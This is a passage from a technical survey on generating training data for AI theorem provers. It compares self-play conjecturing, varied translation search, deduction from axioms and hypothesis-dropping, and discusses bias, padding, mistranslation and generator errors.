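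Minimo also learns from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then adds that theorem and its proof to the training data. It adds only new theorems, because searches rediscover facts like 0 = 0 extremely often. When Poesia and colleagues turned off this reuse of failed searches, the provable conjectures became easy and stayed easy in all three subjects they tested. Minimo was not trained on human text, so a model can drift toward easy problems without inheriting human preferences.

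With the reuse turned on, the average proof grew over five rounds from 2.67 steps to 5 in group theory, from 2.75 to 4.21 in propositional logic, and from 2.36 to 3.35 in arithmetic. The prover also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an introductory Lean game, neither of which was in its training data.

However, Minimo's harder conjectures were mostly just longer. In the last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, where e is the group's identity element. Multiplying by e changes nothing, and $(g^{-1})^2$ is e by assumption, so both sides equal e. The proof took nine steps, but a person would learn nothing from it. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the system's fixed library: Minimo can't define new concepts or reuse its theorems as lemmas, so it makes problems harder by making them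 more complicated.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), short for Self-play Theorem Prover, starts with a language model that has already learned from text. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that the current prover could barely prove, which pushes it toward harder ones as the prover improves. The prover learns by expert iteration. It keeps attempting the original training theorems as well as the new conjectures, as *Bourbaki* (2025) explains, so at least part of its practice doesn't depend on what the conjecturer writes.

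STP proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved 65.0% of miniF2F's test problems, slightly more than Goedel-Prover's 62.7%. These scores show that generated problems can be useful for training, but they don't measure how varied the problems are.

According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even though they start from diverse existing statements. Machine learning researchers call this mode collapse, and here it is evidence of a bias in the model or its training, not in the starting statements.

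A comparison with chess suggests why this drift can happen. If a chess program always plays the same opening, its opponent can learn to beat it. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that a conjecturer and a prover cooperate rather than compete. The conjecturer therefore has no opponent to exploit its repetition, and if it is trained only to write barely provable theorems, it could succeed with endless variations on a single theorem. Developers have to discourage this repetition separately.

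The prover's ability also limits how hard invented problems can be. Leang and colleagues had a language model write new questions to fit example solutions. When they asked for harder questions, the model often failed to solve them, which kept advanced problems out of the collection.

### How much a prover depends on wording

The clearest evidence of bias in the models themselves comes from rewording problems without changing their mathematics. For *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026), Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues rewrote each of miniF2F's 488 problems in 5 to 15 ways, for example by reordering terms or applying simple algebraic identities. This gave about 5,700 statements in all. Each rewrite has a Lean certificate of equivalence. People also removed any that changed the mathematical content, which the certificates could miss because any two true theorems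 are formally equivalent.

The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B were:

| Statements attempted | Validation half, 8 attempts | Test half, 8 attempts | Test half, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4% | 61.7% | 66.8% |
| One random rewrite | 71.1% | 59.7% | 64.8% |
| Eight random rewrites, sharing the attempts | 77.2% | 64.0% | 68.8% |

All three provers in the main tests did worse on a random rewrite than on the original. A random rewrite may be clumsier, so this alone doesn't prove that the provers depend on familiarity. But with eight attempts, DeepSeek's prover lost 7.3 percentage points on the validation half and only 2.0 on the test half. Developers often use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, and Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that the prover had become dependent on how those problems look.

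Dividing the attempts among eight rewrites recovered much of the loss and, on the test half, did better than using the original statements. In several cases, the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts at a rewrite, or in all 16. The main experiments covered provers that write a proof directly, so models that reason first may be less sensitive to rewording.

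In expert iteration, if a prover fails on a theorem because of its wording, that wording is missing from the next round of training data. Attempting several equivalent versions of each unsolved theorem would give the prover another chance to find a proof.

### Searching for varied translations

A formalizer can also produce the different versions. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FormalEvolve*, allow it up to 100 language model calls per problem. The system starts with a few drafts and saves every one that compiles. It then picks a saved draft and has a model edit it, rewrite it or combine it with another. Using a draft once roughly halves its weight in later picks, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same one. If the model repeats itself or its edits fail to compile, a program rearranges parts of the formula without calling the model.

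They compared this with plain sampling and with a system that used the same models and could repair errors but saved no drafts. A judge model filtered the translations, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then attempted each problem 64 times.

| Test set and method | Problems with an accepted translation | Share of accepted translations from the top tenth of problems | Problems with a proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
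| CombiBench, plain sampling | 44.0% | 63.7% | 8 of 100 |
| CombiBench, repair without saved drafts | 53.0% | 58.8% | 9 of 100 |
| CombiBench, FormalEvolve | 58.0% | 53.1% | 13 of 100 |
| ProofNet, plain sampling | 71.5% | 24.3% | 41 of 186 |
| ProofNet, repair without saved drafts | 82.8% | 24.1% | 40 of 186 |
| ProofNet, FormalEvolve | 84.9% | 22.9% | 45 of 186 |

With plain sampling, ten CombiBench problems supplied 64% of the accepted translations. A developer who kept every accepted translation would have a large collection made up mostly of versions of those ten problems.

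Plain sampling did much better on ProofNet, which was in the formalizer's training data, than on CombiBench. This looks like a preference for familiar material, but the gap could also arise because combinatorics is harder to formalize. Removing the automatic rearrangements lowered coverage of CombiBench from 58.0% to 50.0% but raised coverage of ProofNet from 84.9% to 87.1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that forced variety helps when a model's usual approach fails but wastes calls when that approach already works.

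The proof results need some caution. In a manual check, 42 of 50 accepted ProofNet translations (84%) were faithful, compared with 41 of the 58 theorems (71%) that the prover completed across both sets. Unfaithful statements are often easier to prove, so a search that gives a prover many versions of a theorem also makes it more likely to prove an unfaithful one.

Stronger models reduce the need for this kind of search. With a newer formalizer and GPT-5.4 making the repairs, 86% of CombiBench problems got an accepted translation without saved drafts, and 88% got one with them. The search still increased variety. The number of distinct accepted translations rose from 1,886 to 3,238, and the share of translations that came from the top tenth of problems fell from 31% to 22%.

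### Measuring variety

Lu and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If $s_i$ is the number of accepted translations of problem i, and there are N problems, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2N \sum_i s_i}.$$

G measures only how evenly the accepted translations are spread over the source problems. If four problems have 12 accepted translations between them, G is 0 when each problem has three. When one problem has all 12, G is 0.75, the highest possible value for four problems. On CombiBench, FormalEvolve's G was 0.759, compared with 0.790 for the system that saved no drafts. But even a hundred nearly identical inequalities would have a G of 0 if each had three translations.

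The other measures have gaps of their own:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Topic counts | Neglected fields | Near-copies within a topic, and labelling mistakes |
| Number of distinct statements | Exact repeats | Statements that differ only in a number or the order of terms |
| Difficulty or proof length | A drift toward easy problems | Padding, as in Minimo's group theory conjecture |
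| Success on equivalent rewrites | Dependence on wording | A lack of variety in the mathematics |
| Scores on tests from several fields | Gaps in what the prover can do | Fields that the tests leave out |

To find out why a finished collection is narrow, a developer could count topics in the English problems, then again after compilation, after the judge's check and after proof search, since measuring only the finished collection can't identify the cause. If graph theory made up 5% of the English problems and 5% of the translations that compiled, but only 1% of those that the judge accepted, an expert could then read the rejected graph theory statements to see whether they were bad translations or good ones that the judge had wrongly rejected.

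## Generating problems by logical deduction instead of with a language model

A developer can avoid mistranslation by deriving statements from a subject's axioms. Each step preserves truth, so if the axioms hold, every result is a theorem, and the steps leading to it are its proof. Quesnel and Sileo propose replacing language models, which they consider costly to check and biased towards familiar problems, with this method. Deriving some theorem is also easier than proving a given one, because a generator can accept any theorem it reaches, whereas a prover has to reach a particular one (Wang and Deng, 2020, *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*).

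### A theorem in three steps

Programs that derive theorems often work with clauses. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must hold. For example, "if P, then Q" becomes "not P, or Q". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, a rule called resolution removes that pair and combines the rest into a new clause.

The following example comes from Quesnel and Sileo's appendix, in plainer notation. B′ is the complement of B (everything outside B). If A and B share any elements, w(A, B) is one of them.

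| | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B are disjoint, or w(A, B) is in A | Axiom |
| 2 | A and B are disjoint, or w(A, B) is in B | Axiom |
| 3 | x is not in B′, or x is not in B | Axiom |
| 4 | A is not a subset of B, or x is not in A, or x is in B | Axiom |
| 5 | A and B′ are disjoint, or w(A, B′) is not in B | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | A and C are disjoint, or A is not a subset of B, or w(A, C) is in B | 1 and 4 |
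| 7 | A and B′ are disjoint, or A is not a subset of B | 5 and 6 |

Clause 5 comes from replacing B with B′ in clause 2 and x with w(A, B′) in clause 3. One clause then contains "w(A, B′) is in B′" and the other contains its negation, so both statements disappear. The other two steps work the same way. Clause 7 is the small theorem that if A is a subset of B, then A has nothing in common with the complement of B.

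### Saturation

Saturation means repeating such steps until no new consequences appear or time runs out. Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems*, describe a version that starts with all the axioms in a queue:

1. The program takes a clause from the queue. It usually picks the one that scores best on some measure, such as shortness, but sometimes picks the oldest, so that no clause waits forever.
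2. It discards the clause if an earlier clause already covers it.
3. Otherwise, it combines the clause with every clause it has processed and adds the results to the queue.
4. It repeats these steps until the queue is empty or time runs out.

The program derives "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is human" and "every human is mortal", then stops. It never finishes if it starts from "0 is a number" and "if n is a number, so is n + 1", because it derives that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and so on. Rich sets of axioms usually lead to endless derivations too, so the time limit and the order of the queue determine which theorems the program derives.

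Provers normally use saturation to prove a single statement. They add its negation and stop when they reach a contradiction. A generator leaves out the negation and keeps the clauses it derives.

### Quesnel and Sileo's system

The system combines three existing programs, none of which uses a language model. Its axioms come from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Proving), a library for testing automatic provers. A prover called E keeps deriving clauses from one set of axioms, up to a time limit, and records which clauses each new clause came from.

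A program called AGInTRater then scores the results for interest. It marks down cumbersome formulas. It favours clauses that bring together symbols that rarely appear together in the axioms, and clauses that lead to other interesting ones. The system keeps the top scorers, and a second prover, Vampire, determines the correct answers to three kinds of task:

- **Entailment.** The model sees a theorem and a set of premises, some of which the system may have added, removed or replaced. It must decide whether the theorem follows from those premises alone.
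- **Premise selection.** The model must pick the smallest set of premises that proves the theorem from a list that includes irrelevant ones.
- **Proof reconstruction.** The model sees all the clauses of a proof in random order and must name the two clauses from which each derived clause came.

The entailment task for clause 7 gives clauses 5 and 6 and two irrelevant clauses, and the correct answer is "true". Without clause 5, the answer would be "false", even though clause 7 is still a theorem of set theory.

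In 2025 Quesnel and Sileo tested three sizes of GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, on 3,000 problems in algebra, field theory, geometry, set theory and topology. The average scores across the three tasks were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| Medium | 68% | 48% | 38% |
| Hard | 54% | 37% | 29% |
| Very hard | 44% | 41% | 35% |

The two smaller models did slightly better on the "very hard" problems than on the "hard" ones, so the difficulty settings are only approximate. Proof reconstruction was the hardest task. Quesnel and Sileo write that even leading models with more reasoning time failed to rebuild harder proofs. In their appendix, however, GPT-5 at high effort correctly rebuilt all nine steps of a topology proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 made mistakes or left steps out. These models are all from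 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### What "valid by construction" covers

Deriving a theorem is informative only if its axioms are consistent, because every statement follows from contradictory axioms. TPTP's *AGInT*, an outline of a related theorem generator, therefore specifies consistent axioms as the input. Whether the derivations are correct also depends on the programs that produce them. E and Vampire are large provers, and neither relies on a small kernel like Lean's to check its proofs.

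To find the smallest set of premises, the system removes premises and has Vampire check whether the theorem still follows. If Vampire finds a proof, the removed premise was unnecessary. If it reaches its time limit, the premise may be necessary, or the proof may be hard to find. A "true" answer in the entailment task is therefore more reliable than a "false" one that rests on a timeout. Quesnel and Sileo acknowledge this limitation.

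A valid theorem can also come with a wrong answer. In the paper's printed example of premise selection, the theorem is that no inductive set (a kind of infinite set) can lie inside the complement of a class that contains everything. Premise 1 is that the complement of such a class lies inside every class, including the empty one. Premise 3 is that no inductive set lies inside a class that lies inside the empty class. These two premises prove the theorem, but the answer key gives premises 1, 3 and 7, even though the list has only four premises. This may be a slip in the appendix rather than a fault in the generator.

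Sileo's group later found that such errors are common in problem generators. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) describe a collection of 50 programs that generate reasoning problems without a language model. They fixed several subtle errors in their own programs, then found serious defects in two other collections, affecting 13 of the 105 generators in Reasoning Gym and nine generators in SynLogic. One SynLogic program fills a number grid and then adds "less than" and "greater than" signs at random, regardless of the numbers. With four signs, only one stored solution in sixteen satisfies its puzzle. Sileo and colleagues conclude that the results "challenge the assumption that procedural data is correct by construction".

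### Triviality and variety

Most consequences of a set of axioms are dull, so a generator depends heavily on its filter to pick out the interesting ones. Quesnel and Sileo call the interest score a heuristic and don't claim that it matches human judgment. TPTP's *Automatic Theorem Discovery* lists an "imprecise understanding of interestingness" among the field's open issues.

The nine-step topology theorem passed the filter even though it is mostly padding around one axiom. It starts with the topology that a set A would inherit from a space X, generates a topology from it, generates another from that one, and takes the union of all the open sets. If some collection of sets includes this union, and all the sets in the collection share an element, then A is a subset of X. Generating a topology from a topology changes nothing, and the axiom already makes A a subset of X if the inherited topology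 contains any set at all. Minimo's longest group theory conjecture is padded in much the same way.

Quesnel and Sileo say their method explores for "maximal diversity", but they don't measure diversity or compare their theorems with those of another generator. Using axioms avoids the preferences a model learns from human text but introduces others, because the choice of axioms, E's search order and the interest score all influence which theorems the method produces.

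The form of the theorems also limits what they can express. An "if and only if" claim takes at least two clauses, so a generator that outputs single clauses can produce only part of it. Olympiad problems often involve sums, finite sets or unknown functions, which are awkward to express in basic first-order logic (the logic of TPTP's clauses). A developer who wants to train a Lean prover on these theorems also has to convert them to Lean and match their symbols to Mathlib's definitions. The conversion can follow fixed rules, but someone has to write and check them.

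### Training on the generated tasks

The 2025 paper leaves training to future work. In a 2026 paper also called *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo included the entailment and reconstruction tasks in a mix of 28 task families. They trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on ordinary text with this mix added. Adding the mix raised the probability that the models assigned to correct answers on a set of reasoning tests, and the models predicted ordinary text equally well or slightly better. Results were best when generated problems made up about a third of the training text. The experiment doesn't show how much the two TPTP tasks contributed.

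The later paper's list of 50 generators omits those two tasks but includes new ones in Lean and in Metamath, another proof language. Adding the whole collection to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its score on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, from 33.1 to 41.7, and its score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, from 46.8% to 47.8%. None of the main tests requires a formal proof, so the results don't show whether the collection would improve a prover.

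Sileo and colleagues also found that correct material isn't always useful for training. In tasks such as finding the shortest path through a graph, models learned more from the short final answer than from a correct transcript of the algorithm that finds it.

These generators still use rejection sampling. Lacombe and colleagues report that many of their tasks rely on it, and on external solvers whose running times vary widely. But each attempt takes little compute. The team generated 10 million mostly easy examples in about three days on 48 processor threads, or about 1.2 seconds of one thread's time per example. The mix includes simple arithmetic, so the theorem-proving tasks may take longer.

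### Earlier generators that trained provers

The best evidence that provers can learn from derived theorems comes from older work by Aygün and colleagues. Their generator, the forward proposer, takes ten random resolution steps from the axioms. Every step after the first must use the clause from the step before, which leads to longer proofs. They generated 25,000 training theorems for each of ten sets of TPTP axioms and had a basic saturation prover attempt them. They then trained a neural network to predict which clauses would end up in a proof, and used its predictions to guide the prover.

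The basic prover solved 255 of 606 human-written theorems, and the guided one solved 326. E solved 529 with its full set of search strategies. A prover trained on derived theorems solved 77 of the 351 theorems that the basic prover couldn't, compared with 45 for one trained on human-written theorems. But the human-written training set was much smaller, because it contained only theorems that the basic prover could already prove. Results also varied by subject, and in number theory the prover solved 4 of 30 theorems both before and after training. Aygün and colleagues note that their generator produces far more easy theorems than hard ones.

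Quesnel and Sileo criticize the forward proposer for taking random steps and argue that saturation is more systematic. Their argument is plausible, but they haven't tested whether a prover learns more from their theorems than from the forward proposer's.

Wang and Deng's MetaGen generates theorems in Metamath, whose only rule of inference is to substitute expressions for variables. MetaGen picks a known theorem, finds existing proofs that establish its hypotheses, and joins them into a longer proof. One version makes these choices at random, and another uses neural networks trained on human proofs. A prover trained on about 21,800 human proofs solved 557 of 2,720 test theorems. Adding 10 million theorems from the random version raised this to 565, and adding 10 million from the neural version instead raised it to 600.

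The familiarity that Quesnel and Sileo see as a flaw seems to have helped here. But people also wrote the test theorems, which favours a generator that imitates human-written ones.

MetaGen can produce vacuous theorems, whose hypotheses contradict each other, even though every step is valid. In Wang and Deng's example, one proof shows that if $x^2 = 1$ and $x > 0$, then $x = 1$, and another shows that if $x = 5$, then $x > 0$. Joining them gives the theorem that if $x = 5$ and $x^2 = 1$, then $x = 1$. Wang and Deng see no easy way to prevent this, because checking whether hypotheses are consistent can be as hard as proving theorems in general. Saturation can eliminate some vacuous theorems, because once a program has derived that two hypotheses conflict, it can discard any clause that merely adds a conclusion to them.

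### Dropping a hypothesis

A program can also generate problems by altering theorems that already have proofs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, remove one hypothesis from a proved Lean theorem and ask a model for a counterexample to what remains. The inequality $\sqrt{xy} \le \frac{x+y}{2}$, for example, has the hypotheses that x and y are at least 0. Dropping the one about x gives this problem:

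```lean
example : ∃ x y : ℝ, 0 ≤ y ∧ ¬ (√(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2) := by
  sorry
```

One counterexample is x = −1 and y = 0, which makes the left side of the inequality 0 and the right side −1/2. Any counterexample must violate the missing hypothesis, so Li and colleagues also give the model partial credit for proving that its example violates it.

Unlike deduction, this method doesn't guarantee that the new problem has a solution. Li and colleagues first remove hypotheses that the original proof doesn't use, but a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For example, someone might prove that $x^2 \ge 0$ for positive x by multiplying two positive numbers. Dropping "x is positive" leaves a true statement, so there is no counterexample to find.

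The method turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 candidate problems, taking less than a second per theorem. After training on such problems, the system solved 54.1% of the held-out ones within nine attempts, compared with 39.9% for the best existing prover. Some of the unsolved problems may have no solution, and others may be too hard. Training stopped improving the system after about half a pass through the data, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that much of the data is redundant.

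The trained system can also help check translations. Given 3,000 unprovable Lean statements translated from FormalMATH problems, it found counterexamples to 313, about one in ten, within nine attempts. The best existing prover found 249.

Even a simple rule for altering theorems can be wrong. One theorem in the paper concludes that the 14th term of a sequence is *not* 523, so a counterexample needs a 14th term of 523. An earlier draft asked for a sequence whose 14th term was not 523, and labelled one such sequence correct. A reader pointed out the mistake, and the revised paper corrects it. A wrong rule can spoil every problem it produces, whereas a language model's errors vary from problem to problem.

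### What a builder gains and gives up

| | Deduction from axioms | Translation by a language model | Dropping a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | Guaranteed if the axioms and programs are sound | Unknown until a prover settles it | Unknown until a prover settles it |
| Proof | Included, in small logical steps | Requires a separate search | Requires a separate search |
| Faithfulness | No original text to misstate | Must be checked | No original text to misstate |
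| Subjects | Those with suitable axioms | Whatever people have written about and Lean's library can express | Those of the original theorems |
| Common weakness | Trivial or contrived theorems | Mistranslations | Redundant or unsolvable problems |

For a developer, the main benefit of deduction is probably that each theorem comes with a proof, since searching for proofs can take far more computation than translating problems. The main drawback is less control over the subject. A developer can't ask a saturation program for a specific problem, such as the one about the ladies' tea club, whereas a translator needs only the English text. If the developer wants English versions of the derived theorems, someone also has to check that those translations are faithful.

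Mixing generated proofs with human ones can make up for some of these weaknesses. Wang and Deng's prover did best when trained on both. With only a tenth of the human proofs, adding a million generated ones raised the number of test theorems it solved from 454 to 472, close to the 476 it solved with twice as many human proofs and no generated ones. A developer training a prover for olympiad problems could therefore use translated problems for the main subjects and add derived theorems for practice in basic reasoning. The right proportion is uncertain. Lacombe and colleagues' best mix was one-third generated problems, but they were training small general-purpose models, not provers.
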